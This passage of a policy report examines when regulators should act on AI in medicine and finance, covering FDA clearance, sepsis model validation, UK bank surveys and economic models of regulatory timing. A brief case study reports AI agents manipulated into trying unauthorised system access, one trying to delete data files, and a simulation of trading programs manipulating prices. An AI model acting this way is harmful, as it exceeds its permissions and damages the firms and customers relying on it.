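Congress also let makers sell a moderate-risk device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, a route known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing as the points of comparison. The new device can then be the comparison for the next one. Makers of novel devices can use a route called De Novo, and high-risk devices need full approval with clinical evidence.

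The exemption was meant to be temporary, but it shaped oversight for decades. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA was still clearing some high-risk types of device by comparing them with earlier devices, more than thirty years after the law. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, concluded that comparison could not reliably show that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the route, but Congress kept it. Of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through full approval.

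The law left some oversight in place. Makers of AI devices must register, list their products and report harmful events. Comparing a new device with a good older one can also be a sensible test. The EU's exemption for older high-risk AI systems is narrower in one respect, because a new system cannot qualify by resembling an old one.

American regulation of medical devices has been slow to change, even when few people objected. The FDA reviews a device as it is at one moment, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps updating. In 2019 the agency proposed letting makers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Congress authorised this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

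The FDA had authorised no generative AI device by September 2026. The first will probably need De Novo review, and later devices could then seek clearance by comparison with it. If the agency wants a high standard of evidence, the deadline for setting it therefore depends on when the agency authorises that first device. Adoption figures can't be used to determine this deadline.

### A sepsis model tested after hospitals had adopted it

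Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

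The Michigan team measured how often Epic's model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The company had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

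Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hospitals again adopted the model before anyone outside the company had tested it at several sites, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. The first such test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

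The new version was clearly better, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, while the original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But at a threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients the new version flagged did not develop sepsis. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many of the cases it expected to catch, so a test at one hospital is a poor substitute for a test at another.

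Epic's other models have a mixed record. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and found that three models, for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, performed below the range Epic had reported. Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate performed about as well as Epic had said.

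In ONC's 2024 survey, 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74 percent for bias. The shares that had tested all or most of their models were 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias, up from 63 and 44 percent a year earlier. At 15 percent of hospitals, the respondent did not know whether models had been tested for accuracy, and at 21 percent, whether they had been tested for bias. Everson and colleagues also counted monitoring after installation, and found that about a third of hospitals with predictive AI did none of the three checks on most of their models.

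Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't measure how good the tests were. They do show that many hospitals became able to test without a national requirement, which should make one easier to add. Small independent hospitals would find a requirement hardest to meet because they have fewer staff who can run a test.

### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors who always work with AI may become worse at working without it, and a rule requiring them to check the software would then achieve less. The best-known evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others.

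One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after doctors started using AI software. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months of part-time AI use may have been enough to weaken a well-established skill.

Other explanations are possible, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so doctors may have had less time for each patient. Even with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less than before it arrived. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the software. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was also wide, at 1.6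 to 10.5 percentage points.

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 88 percent of doctors were concerned about losing skills, and the concern was strongest among those in their first ten years of practice (Pennic, 2026, *AMA Survey*). The survey did not measure performance, but newer doctors have good reason to worry, because those who trained with AI software may never have acquired skills that an experienced doctor can relearn.

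Hospitals could slow the loss of skill by having doctors do a fixed share of examinations unaided and tracking how many adenomas they find. If the software works, some patients would get a less thorough examination. The tracking would also supply the missing indicator, because a falling unaided detection rate would signal that human review will soon be hard to restore.

### The FDA's position on tools outside device regulation

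The FDA can regulate only software that legally counts as a device, which depends largely on whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2016 Congress excluded software for hospital administration, software for keeping patient records, and software that advises a professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that only drafts visit notes probably isn't a device, but a version that suggests a diagnosis might be. Whether a proprietary risk score counts as a device depends partly on whether a doctor can see how the model calculated the score.

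The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent guidance on decision-support and wellness products as somewhat deregulatory. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), asking for comments on how to assess their risk, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the agency to leave out software that is not legally a device.

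RAPS's *GenAI* summarised the comments when more than 500 had arrived. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and doctors' groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. The sepsis results only partly support that argument. Epic could have published better tests, but no developer could have found the right threshold for Michigan without Michigan's data.

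A discussion paper is an early step. If rules for generative devices take as long as the FDA's policy on planned software changes, they will arrive in 2032. Even then, they would not cover note-taking software or a general chatbot whose maker does not offer it for medical use.

### Which lock-in points have passed

It is probably too late to demand full clinical evidence for imaging and other devices already cleared, because the FDA would have to reopen hundreds of decisions. Monitoring after sale is still feasible, since makers are already registered and must report harms. Congress has ordered the agency to say whether it needs new powers for this. Confidence in both judgements is fairly high. Human review could become hard to add sooner if the Polish result holds up elsewhere, but one observational study is not enough to estimate when.

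A rule requiring approval before use would probably be hard to add now for predictive models as a group, since most hospitals already have them and many use them for several tasks. A local testing requirement can still be added. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second sepsis model, they kept the original running in the background without showing its scores to staff, which let them compare the two on the same patients. These were large organisations with research staff, so smaller hospitals might need help or a shared testing service to meet such a requirement.

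Note-taking software has spread fastest, but it has probably not yet become hard to audit or withdraw. Most doctors wrote their own notes until recently and could do so again, though they would resent the extra hours. Auditors need the recording of a visit to check the note, so if vendors delete recordings, nobody can check the older notes. A rule to keep a random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, would be cheap now. In two or three years, withdrawal may be much harder, especially if hospitals use the time saved to schedule more patients. Confidence is moderate because the survey shows how many hospitals have the software but not how many visits it covers.

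General chatbots are the hardest to judge because no hospital or regulator has a list of which doctors use them or for which patients. Past advice can already be audited only where a doctor kept the conversation. Doctors are still liable for their treatment decisions, whatever software they used. Hospitals can also still offer staff an approved chatbot that keeps logs. Its usage figures would be the first reliable adoption data, although they would leave out doctors who preferred their own chatbot.

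## Finance

The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveys of AI in British financial firms, conducted in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, are the best example so far of regulators tracking AI use among the firms they supervise. They also show that the share of firms using AI can stop being a useful warning while the firms' dependence on AI is still growing.

### A headline rate near its ceiling

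The share of firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the share was 86 percent in the fourth survey, whose results came out on 26 October 2026.

The regulators caution against comparing the three figures directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. The survey had 118 respondents in 2024, 50 of them UK banks, and 196 in 2026, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Adoption in 2024 ranged from 57 percent in the group that includes exchanges and payment firms to 95 percent among insurers, so a different mix of firms could move the total by several points. Even if the respondents in both years had been random samples, the true rise since 2024 could have been anywhere from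 2 to 20 points. The respondents are probably larger than the average financial firm, which partly explains why a general government survey found only 21 percent adoption in finance and real estate in early 2025.

With those reservations, the three readings fit a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. A curve through the first and last readings gives 74 percent for 2024, one point below the actual figure, and 93 percent for 2028. Growth on this curve peaks around the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI now accounts for 56 percent of the AI systems that firms report, so most of those systems arrived after growth in the headline rate had peaked.

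Firms' plans predicted the AI adoption rate well. In 2022, 58 percent of firms used AI and another 14 percent planned to, for a total of 72 percent, and by 2024, 75 percent used it. In 2024, users and planners together made up 85 percent of firms, and by 2026, 86 percent used AI. Firms had expected to carry out their 2024 plans within three years but took two. But the adoption rate can rise by only 14 more points, however much the systems firms use change.

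### Growing reliance on outside vendors

Other indicators from the same surveys are still changing. The table combines figures from the Bank's 2024 report, DIGIT, and Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

| Indicator | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Outside vendors' share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
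| Outside vendors' share of highly material systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of cloud relationships | Above 73% | 73% | 79% (cloud and computing) |
| Three largest suppliers' share of model relationships | 18% | 44% | – |

The latest rise in vendors' share of all systems is partly due to a shift in what firms use AI for. Operations and IT grew from 22 to 31 percent of systems, and vendors already supplied 56 percent of those systems in 2024. This shift in use alone would have raised vendors' overall share from 33 to about 36 percent.

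The figure for highly material systems is more relevant to lock-in. Firms rate a system's materiality by factors such as how many customers or how much money it affects and how much it matters to the firm's decisions. Highly material systems fell from 16 to 7 percent of the total, but Wraight notes that their absolute number grew. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms replied. The number of highly material systems from vendors must also have risen by more than half. A bank would have to keep lending while it replaced a vendor's system for approving loans.

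Ten firms reported 43 percent of all the systems, so these shares depend heavily on which large banks answered and how they counted. The reported increase from 35 to 53 percent is large enough that a real rise seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

Reliance on a few cloud companies, by contrast, is not new. A Bank of England survey published in 2020 found that roughly 70 percent of banks and 80 percent of insurers using the cloud for infrastructure relied on just two providers, according to Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules* (2024). The cloud row of the table shows no clear trend, and the 2026 figure covers a slightly wider category. It also counts relationships, so a small contract weighs as much as a bank's main data centre.

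Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 77 percent of firms had deep knowledge of their own systems but only 24 percent had deep knowledge of third-party ones, and that 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms. An auditor who asks a bank how a bought system works may therefore learn only what the vendor told the bank.

Written rules are also more common than checks. In the full survey, 94 percent of firms had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. A rule requiring every firm to monitor its AI systems would mean new work for roughly half. The other half have shown that monitoring is feasible, although the survey does not measure how thorough theirs is.

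### Agents with and without autonomy

In the full survey, 80 percent of firms had deployed AI agents and another 14 percent planned to within a year. The regulators also asked how much the agents could do without a person:

| What the agents may do | Share of full respondents |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
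| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is two firms, so the true rate among similar firms could be anywhere from almost zero to 7 percent. No more than 9 percent of respondents expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The large trading firms seem equally cautious. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

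The same firms can have an 80 percent adoption rate and a 2 percent autonomy rate, so a regulator who saw only the adoption rate would badly overestimate how much control people had given up. The autonomy rate could also change faster than the adoption rate did, because a firm may only have to change an agent's permissions to make it more autonomous. The firm would not need to sign a contract or buy anything, so the change would not appear in procurement records or payment data.

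The main worry about autonomous agents is what they might do together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information and amplify price swings and shortages of cash. The Chinese summary also describes a Wharton business school simulation in which trading programs that never communicated gradually produced manipulated prices by responding to one another. The simulation shows that this can happen, but it is not evidence that it has happened. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

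### Regulators' own experience with AI

Regulators have to recognise a change as well as record it, and many have little practice with AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, including 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other financial regulators. It found that 81 percent of the firms were adopting AI at some level and 40 percent were at an advanced stage, meaning they used it at scale or had reorganised around it. Only 20 percent of regulators were at an advanced stage, and 48 percent were still exploring AI or not engaged with it.

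The gap is smaller for traditional institutions, the firms regulators know best. Financial technology companies made up more than half of the firms surveyed, and 47 percent of them were at an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 30 percent of traditional institutions. The sample was also not random, and firms with something to report about their use of AI may have been more willing to answer.

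Forty-six percent of the regulators used no cloud infrastructure, and 24 percent used no foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. They may have good reasons, such as the need to keep supervisory data secret. They also reported shortages of training, talent and technology, each cited by 45 to 48 percent.

Regulators' inexperience with AI does not seem to have hidden the broad risks from them. They were more concerned than firms about concentration (43 versus 28 percent), but firms, especially traditional ones, were more concerned about losing human oversight (60 versus 42 percent). People who use AI tools every day may notice themselves checking less, while a supervisor sees only a policy that requires checking. The difference could also come from firms and regulators having different jobs, even if they had the same experience with AI.

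A regulator with little experience of AI would most likely be slower to detect changes that nobody thought to ask about. It can count the firms that use AI without having used any itself, but to ask whether an AI agent may approve its own payments, its staff must know that firms can change this setting. An inexperienced regulator would also find it hard to challenge a bank that rated an important system as immaterial. Using AI would help with this, but a regulator that bought the same models as the firms it supervises might miss the same problems they do.

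### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposed indicators that regulators in any country could use. To measure adoption, it suggested the share of institutions of each size that use each type of AI, and inventories of AI uses sorted by financial activity, type of AI and materiality. Where those are unavailable, it suggested substitutes such as patents, job adverts and technology spending.

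Patent applications, one of the substitutes, have already given a poor signal. The AI share of applications by the largest US banks grew for most of a decade and then levelled off for about three years. Late in that period, the US Census Bureau's survey showed AI use by lenders rising sharply. Patents record what banks invent, but banks now buy much of their AI or build it on other companies' models.

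The Board also proposed indicators of dependence on suppliers and asked its members what they collected. Authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation replied.

| Question | Examples of proposed indicators | What authorities were doing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much do firms rely on outside AI? | Share of AI applications that third parties supply, or that run outside the firm | Many collected data |
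| How critical are the services? | Registers of critical AI services; services that banks list in their recovery plans | A few asked, mostly relying on firms' own ratings |
| How concentrated are the suppliers? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on linked suppliers | Several looked at the most-used suppliers |
| Could firms switch? | Cost of switching and time needed; number of competing suppliers | Little sign of detailed work |

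The last row comes closest to measuring lock-in directly, but it has the least data. A regulator can credibly threaten to make a bank move its loan-approval system to another vendor if the move would take three months, but not if it would take three years. The Bank's figure of 53 percent covers who supplies the important systems but not how long it would take to replace them.

The Board also found that some firms class a vendor's model they have modified as third-party while others class it as their own, which makes the 39 and 53 percent figures less certain, and that surveys generally leave out AI suppliers. Few authorities collected any information on whether AI makes firms trade alike, and no direct measure existed. The Board saw little evidence so far that such similar trading affects markets, but it cited a working paper that used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found them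 associated with changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. Outages reveal dependence that firms may not know they have, so a regulator could usefully apply the same method to other AI services.

Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often. The British surveys come out about two years apart, so a change that began just after firms answered the 2024 survey could not appear in published results until October 2026. This two-year detection delay is longer than any in the general business surveys.

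The Board's main follow-up was guidance for firms. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the 12 practices it published on 15 October 2026, after a consultation that began in June. They include keeping records of AI use, monitoring performance, human oversight in proportion to a system's autonomy, and planning for dependence on suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The practices are voluntary, but a firm that kept the recommended records could fill in most of the Board's adoption indicators at little extra cost.

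### Powers over critical suppliers

Britain and the European Union have given regulators direct power over technology companies that many financial firms depend on, much like the FCA's power over LIBOR's administrator.

In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the services that matter to the whole system. The Treasury generally follows the regulators' recommendations but can act without a recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts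 with technology suppliers.

| Step | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Early concern | 2020: Bank publishes figures on reliance on two cloud providers | September 2020: Commission proposes DORA |
| Law | 2023 | In force January 2023 |
| Rules apply | 1 January 2025 | 17 January 2025 |
| First designations | 13 July 2026: four companies | November 2025: 19 companies |

Britain took about six years to go from published evidence to its first designation of critical third parties, and the EU took a little over five years from its proposal. The British rules applied to nobody for their first 18 months in force. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The committee also accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and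 see" approach to AI, a description Breeden (2026) rejected on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The designations came in July, before the committee's deadline, but covered less than it had asked for.

The companies on the British list all belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle groups, and none has developing AI models as its main business. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of firms used OpenAI's models, more than used any other developer's. Firms can buy some of those models through Microsoft's cloud, so the British regulators may be able to oversee part of that use, but not a bank's direct contract with OpenAI.

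The powers are also narrow. Designated companies must meet rules on governance, supply chains and cyber security, and Wraight notes that the oversight concerns resilience. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said the regime was needed because "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". A regulator could use the powers to require a cloud service to recover quickly from an outage, but not to find out whether an AI model running on it rejects too many loan applicants from one ethnic group. The bank remains responsible for that, and in most cases it relies on the vendor for information about the model.

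### Supervising banks' models

Banks used statistical models to set prices and estimate losses long before generative AI, and supervisors already had ways of checking them. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and continue checking them in use. American regulators later considered whether AI needed additional oversight. In 2021, they asked for comments on banks' use of AI and received about 100 letters, on topics including how to explain models' outputs and manage outside suppliers.

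Britain's PRA published principles for managing model risk in 2023. They apply to any technology, but the PRA deliberately included points relevant to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The PRA planned refinements for 2026 and has made AI a core priority in its regular discussions with firms.

Extending existing model oversight to AI is probably the easiest kind of retrofit in any of the three sectors. A bank that already keeps an inventory of models and employs people to test them can add AI systems to the inventory, and the supervisor needs no new law. A general rule on models also avoids arguments about what counts as AI. New York's hiring law, by contrast, had to create the audit, the auditors and the duty to publish all at once.

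The approach works less well for models that banks buy. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of firms said that applying model risk principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty. A bank's testers usually cannot inspect a bought model's training data or stop the vendor from changing the model. Financial Institutions News reports that the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up with industry in May 2025, is working on the risks of concentration among model suppliers. As vendors supply a larger share of banks' most material systems, the banks' testers will be able to examine less of those systems.

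### Dependence has locked in, autonomy has not

Firms' dependence on a few cloud suppliers is almost certainly locked in. It was already high in 2020, and a rule forcing banks to leave those suppliers would now disrupt services that millions of customers use. Lock-in is less certain for AI models. In the Cambridge survey, the three most popular developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had shares of 76, 57 and 35 percent. These add up to 168 percent, so many firms use more than one developer and could probably move some tasks between them. No one has published the data on switching times that would settle the question.

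Regulators can still add oversight of the suppliers, however. The British and EU regimes began long after firms had come to depend on the cloud. They still worked because they left the suppliers in place and gave regulators power over them. The Treasury could add a model developer to the British list under an existing law, which should take far less than six years. Asking vendors to keep old versions of their models would be more urgent, since they cannot recover a version once they delete it.

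Requiring approval before use is still feasible for agents that trade, make payments or decide outcomes for customers, because hardly any firm would have to withdraw one. This is unusual for a requirement that becomes hard to add so early in adoption, and the closest parallel in medicine is generative AI devices. Firms can fairly object that approval could delay useful agents, such as those that stop fraudulent payments within seconds. A rule could exempt agents that only block or pause transactions, since these actions are easier to reverse than a completed payment.

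Regulators might not notice when oversight becomes hard to add. Firms reported their plans for agents only for the next 12 months, so a change in late 2027 would fall outside those plans. It would not appear in survey results until autumn 2028, if the two-year interval holds. The ten firms with the most AI systems account for 43 percent of the total, and supervisors already meet large firms regularly. Asking those ten every quarter whether any agent can trade or make payments without a person's approval would cut the time to detect such a change from about two years to a few months.

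## Deciding when to act: early rules, waiting and preset triggers

A regulator that surveyed ten banks every quarter would learn sooner that AI agents had begun to make payments unsupervised, but it would still have to decide whether to act. Economists who model the choice between acting early and waiting reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of harms.

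### The case for slowing adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back, and the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. Their example of an irreversible step is the use of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which may be impossible to undo even if it harms learning.

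In the model, a sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster occurs if it is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of having a harmful technology instead of the old one in all later years.

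In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Damage after a disaster is one to five times a sector's output, and sectors with the least potential damage adopt first. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the formula gives adoption by about 3 percent of sectors after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and all of them after a little over 40. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little compared with a long and prosperous future.

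Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That matters if firms bear the least harm in the most dangerous sectors. For this case, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-harm sectors choose freely and high-harm sectors may not use the technology until a set date. This is the most practical result in the paper, because a regulator needs only a rough ranking of sectors by danger.

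The figure of 40 to 60 years is illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling experts' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Starting from 10 percent instead shortens the time to full adoption in the slower-growth case from about 43 years to 32. If the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces, faster growth speeds adoption. If regulation can prevent misuse, rapid adoption may be best. The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology.

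### Adopting in order to learn

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the adoption rate in that period, so the planner can't discover the harm then without adopting some AI.

Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. At 30 percent, adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then stop. The 70 percent chance that AI is harmless and brings another 0.9 in the second period adds 0.63 on average, so adoption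 is worthwhile. On these numbers, it is worthwhile up to about a 39 percent chance of harm.

If adoption is irreversible, the best course is to adopt partly. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but does better to stop at about 69 percent and see what happens. At 28 percent, the planner would otherwise adopt nothing, but does better to go to about 42 percent. (Some formulas in the January 2024 draft give different limits, but they do not follow from the draft's own payoffs.)

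The table gives Gans's general results. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI even without learning more, and "lab learning" is his term for learning that does not depend on use.

| How the planner learns | Adoption reversible | Adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

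The row that applies depends on the harm. An auditor can test a screening tool for discrimination with paired CVs before any employer buys it, but a laboratory test could not have shown how much unaided skill doctors lose after months of working with AI. Gans expects laboratory tests to be least reliable where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as students do.

His model also assumes that the planner notices harm within one period and can stop at once. Both assumptions are doubtful, given how long regulators took to withdraw harmful medicines and how little New York City learned from its audit law. Adopting a technology reveals its harms only if someone records them, so the case for adopting in order to learn also supports requiring logs from the start.

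A developer and a regulator may also disagree about the risk, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer expects. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes fail for these reasons. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use any trial results to decide between release and withdrawal.

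### The case for waiting

An early rule can itself cause lock-in. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same types. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety.

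Bryan and Teodoridis also point out that the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which ran to more than 100 pages, never used the words "large language model". They prefer to make firms liable for harm after it happens, and would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Their approach allows some early rules. They cite Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal with approval, and would keep AI out of nuclear plants until its use in less dangerous industries has shown that people can control it.

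Their examples are better evidence that early rules miss problems than that early rules get things wrong. They list New York's hiring law among rules that don't match later concerns, but the Workday case shows that discrimination in hiring is still in dispute. That case is still undecided after almost four years, which shows the weakness of relying on liability. A claimant also needs evidence, and employers may have deleted it.

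Adam Thierer, who expects societies to adapt to problems as they arise, argues that rules against hypothetical harms stop people from trying things whose benefits nobody can foresee. This loss is real but hard to measure, because there are no statistics on products that were never built. His argument would be weaker for harms that people cannot undo by adapting later.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because people and organisations change slowly, and that this slow spread gives institutions time to adapt. The evidence from the three sectors supports this view more for deep uses, such as autonomous agents in finance, than for light ones, such as note-taking software in hospitals. Slow spread also helps less where lock-in comes early in adoption.

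China's 2022 rules on synthetic media, which it called "deep synthesis", are an example of early rules that missed their target. Released on 25 November 2022, they required providers to tell users when content was synthetic and to label it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025) argues in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that the rules could not deal with the effects of ChatGPT's wide use, and that even their terminology became obsolete. New measures on "generative AI" took effect on 15 August 2023.

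The mistake seems to have done little damage. The same agency issued a replacement within nine months, and the new measures still refer providers to the earlier rules for labelling images and video. A regulator that can rewrite its rules in months can risk acting early. The EU took three years and three months to pass its AI Act, so a similar mistake there would do more damage.

### A rule for choosing

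A regulator can reduce much of this disagreement to three numbers. E is the extra cost of acting now, with less knowledge, instead of at the next review. It includes the cost of complying with a badly aimed rule, the useful products firms abandon and the work of rewriting the rule. K is the extra cost of adding the same oversight after lock-in. The third, p, is the chance that lock-in will come before a rule started at the next review could be working.

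Acting now costs E for certain. Waiting costs K with probability p, which is pK on average. Acting now is therefore cheaper when

p > E/K

If E is €20 million and K is €100 million, the regulator should act when p is above 20 percent. Waiting costs €30 million on average when p is 30 percent, but only €10 million when p is 10 percent, so waiting is better in the second case. Acemoglu and Lensman's condition has much the same form, since it also compares a guaranteed amount now with a probability multiplied by a loss.

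The limit differs from one requirement to another. For logs, E might be €1 million and K might be €50 million because lost records can't be recovered, so the regulator should act above 2 percent. For approval before use, E might be €60 million and K €100 million, which puts the limit at 60 percent. These amounts are invented, but errors that leave the ratio of E to K unchanged do not affect the decision.

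#### An uncertain inflection date

Suppose it is December 2026, the next review is in December 2028 and a rule takes two years to work. The regulator's best estimate is that adoption will grow fastest in December 2028 and that human review will lock in four years later, in December 2032. A rule started at the review would work from December 2030, which seems to leave two years to spare.

The four-year gap is a guess, with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the inflection date were certain and errors in the gap were normally distributed, the chance of lock-in before December 2030 would be about 9 percent, and the regulator should wait. But the three curves fitted to the Census figures put the inflection at dates up to 33 months apart. If the inflection date has a standard deviation of 2 years, the combined standard deviation is 2.5 years (the square root of 1.5² + 2²), and the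 chance of lock-in rises to 21 percent, just enough to justify acting.

A regulator who treated the fitted lock-in date as exact would therefore have waited when it should have acted. More uncertainty raises the chance that lock-in comes before the deadline if the best estimate falls after the deadline, and lowers that chance if the best estimate falls before it.

#### Where the rule breaks down

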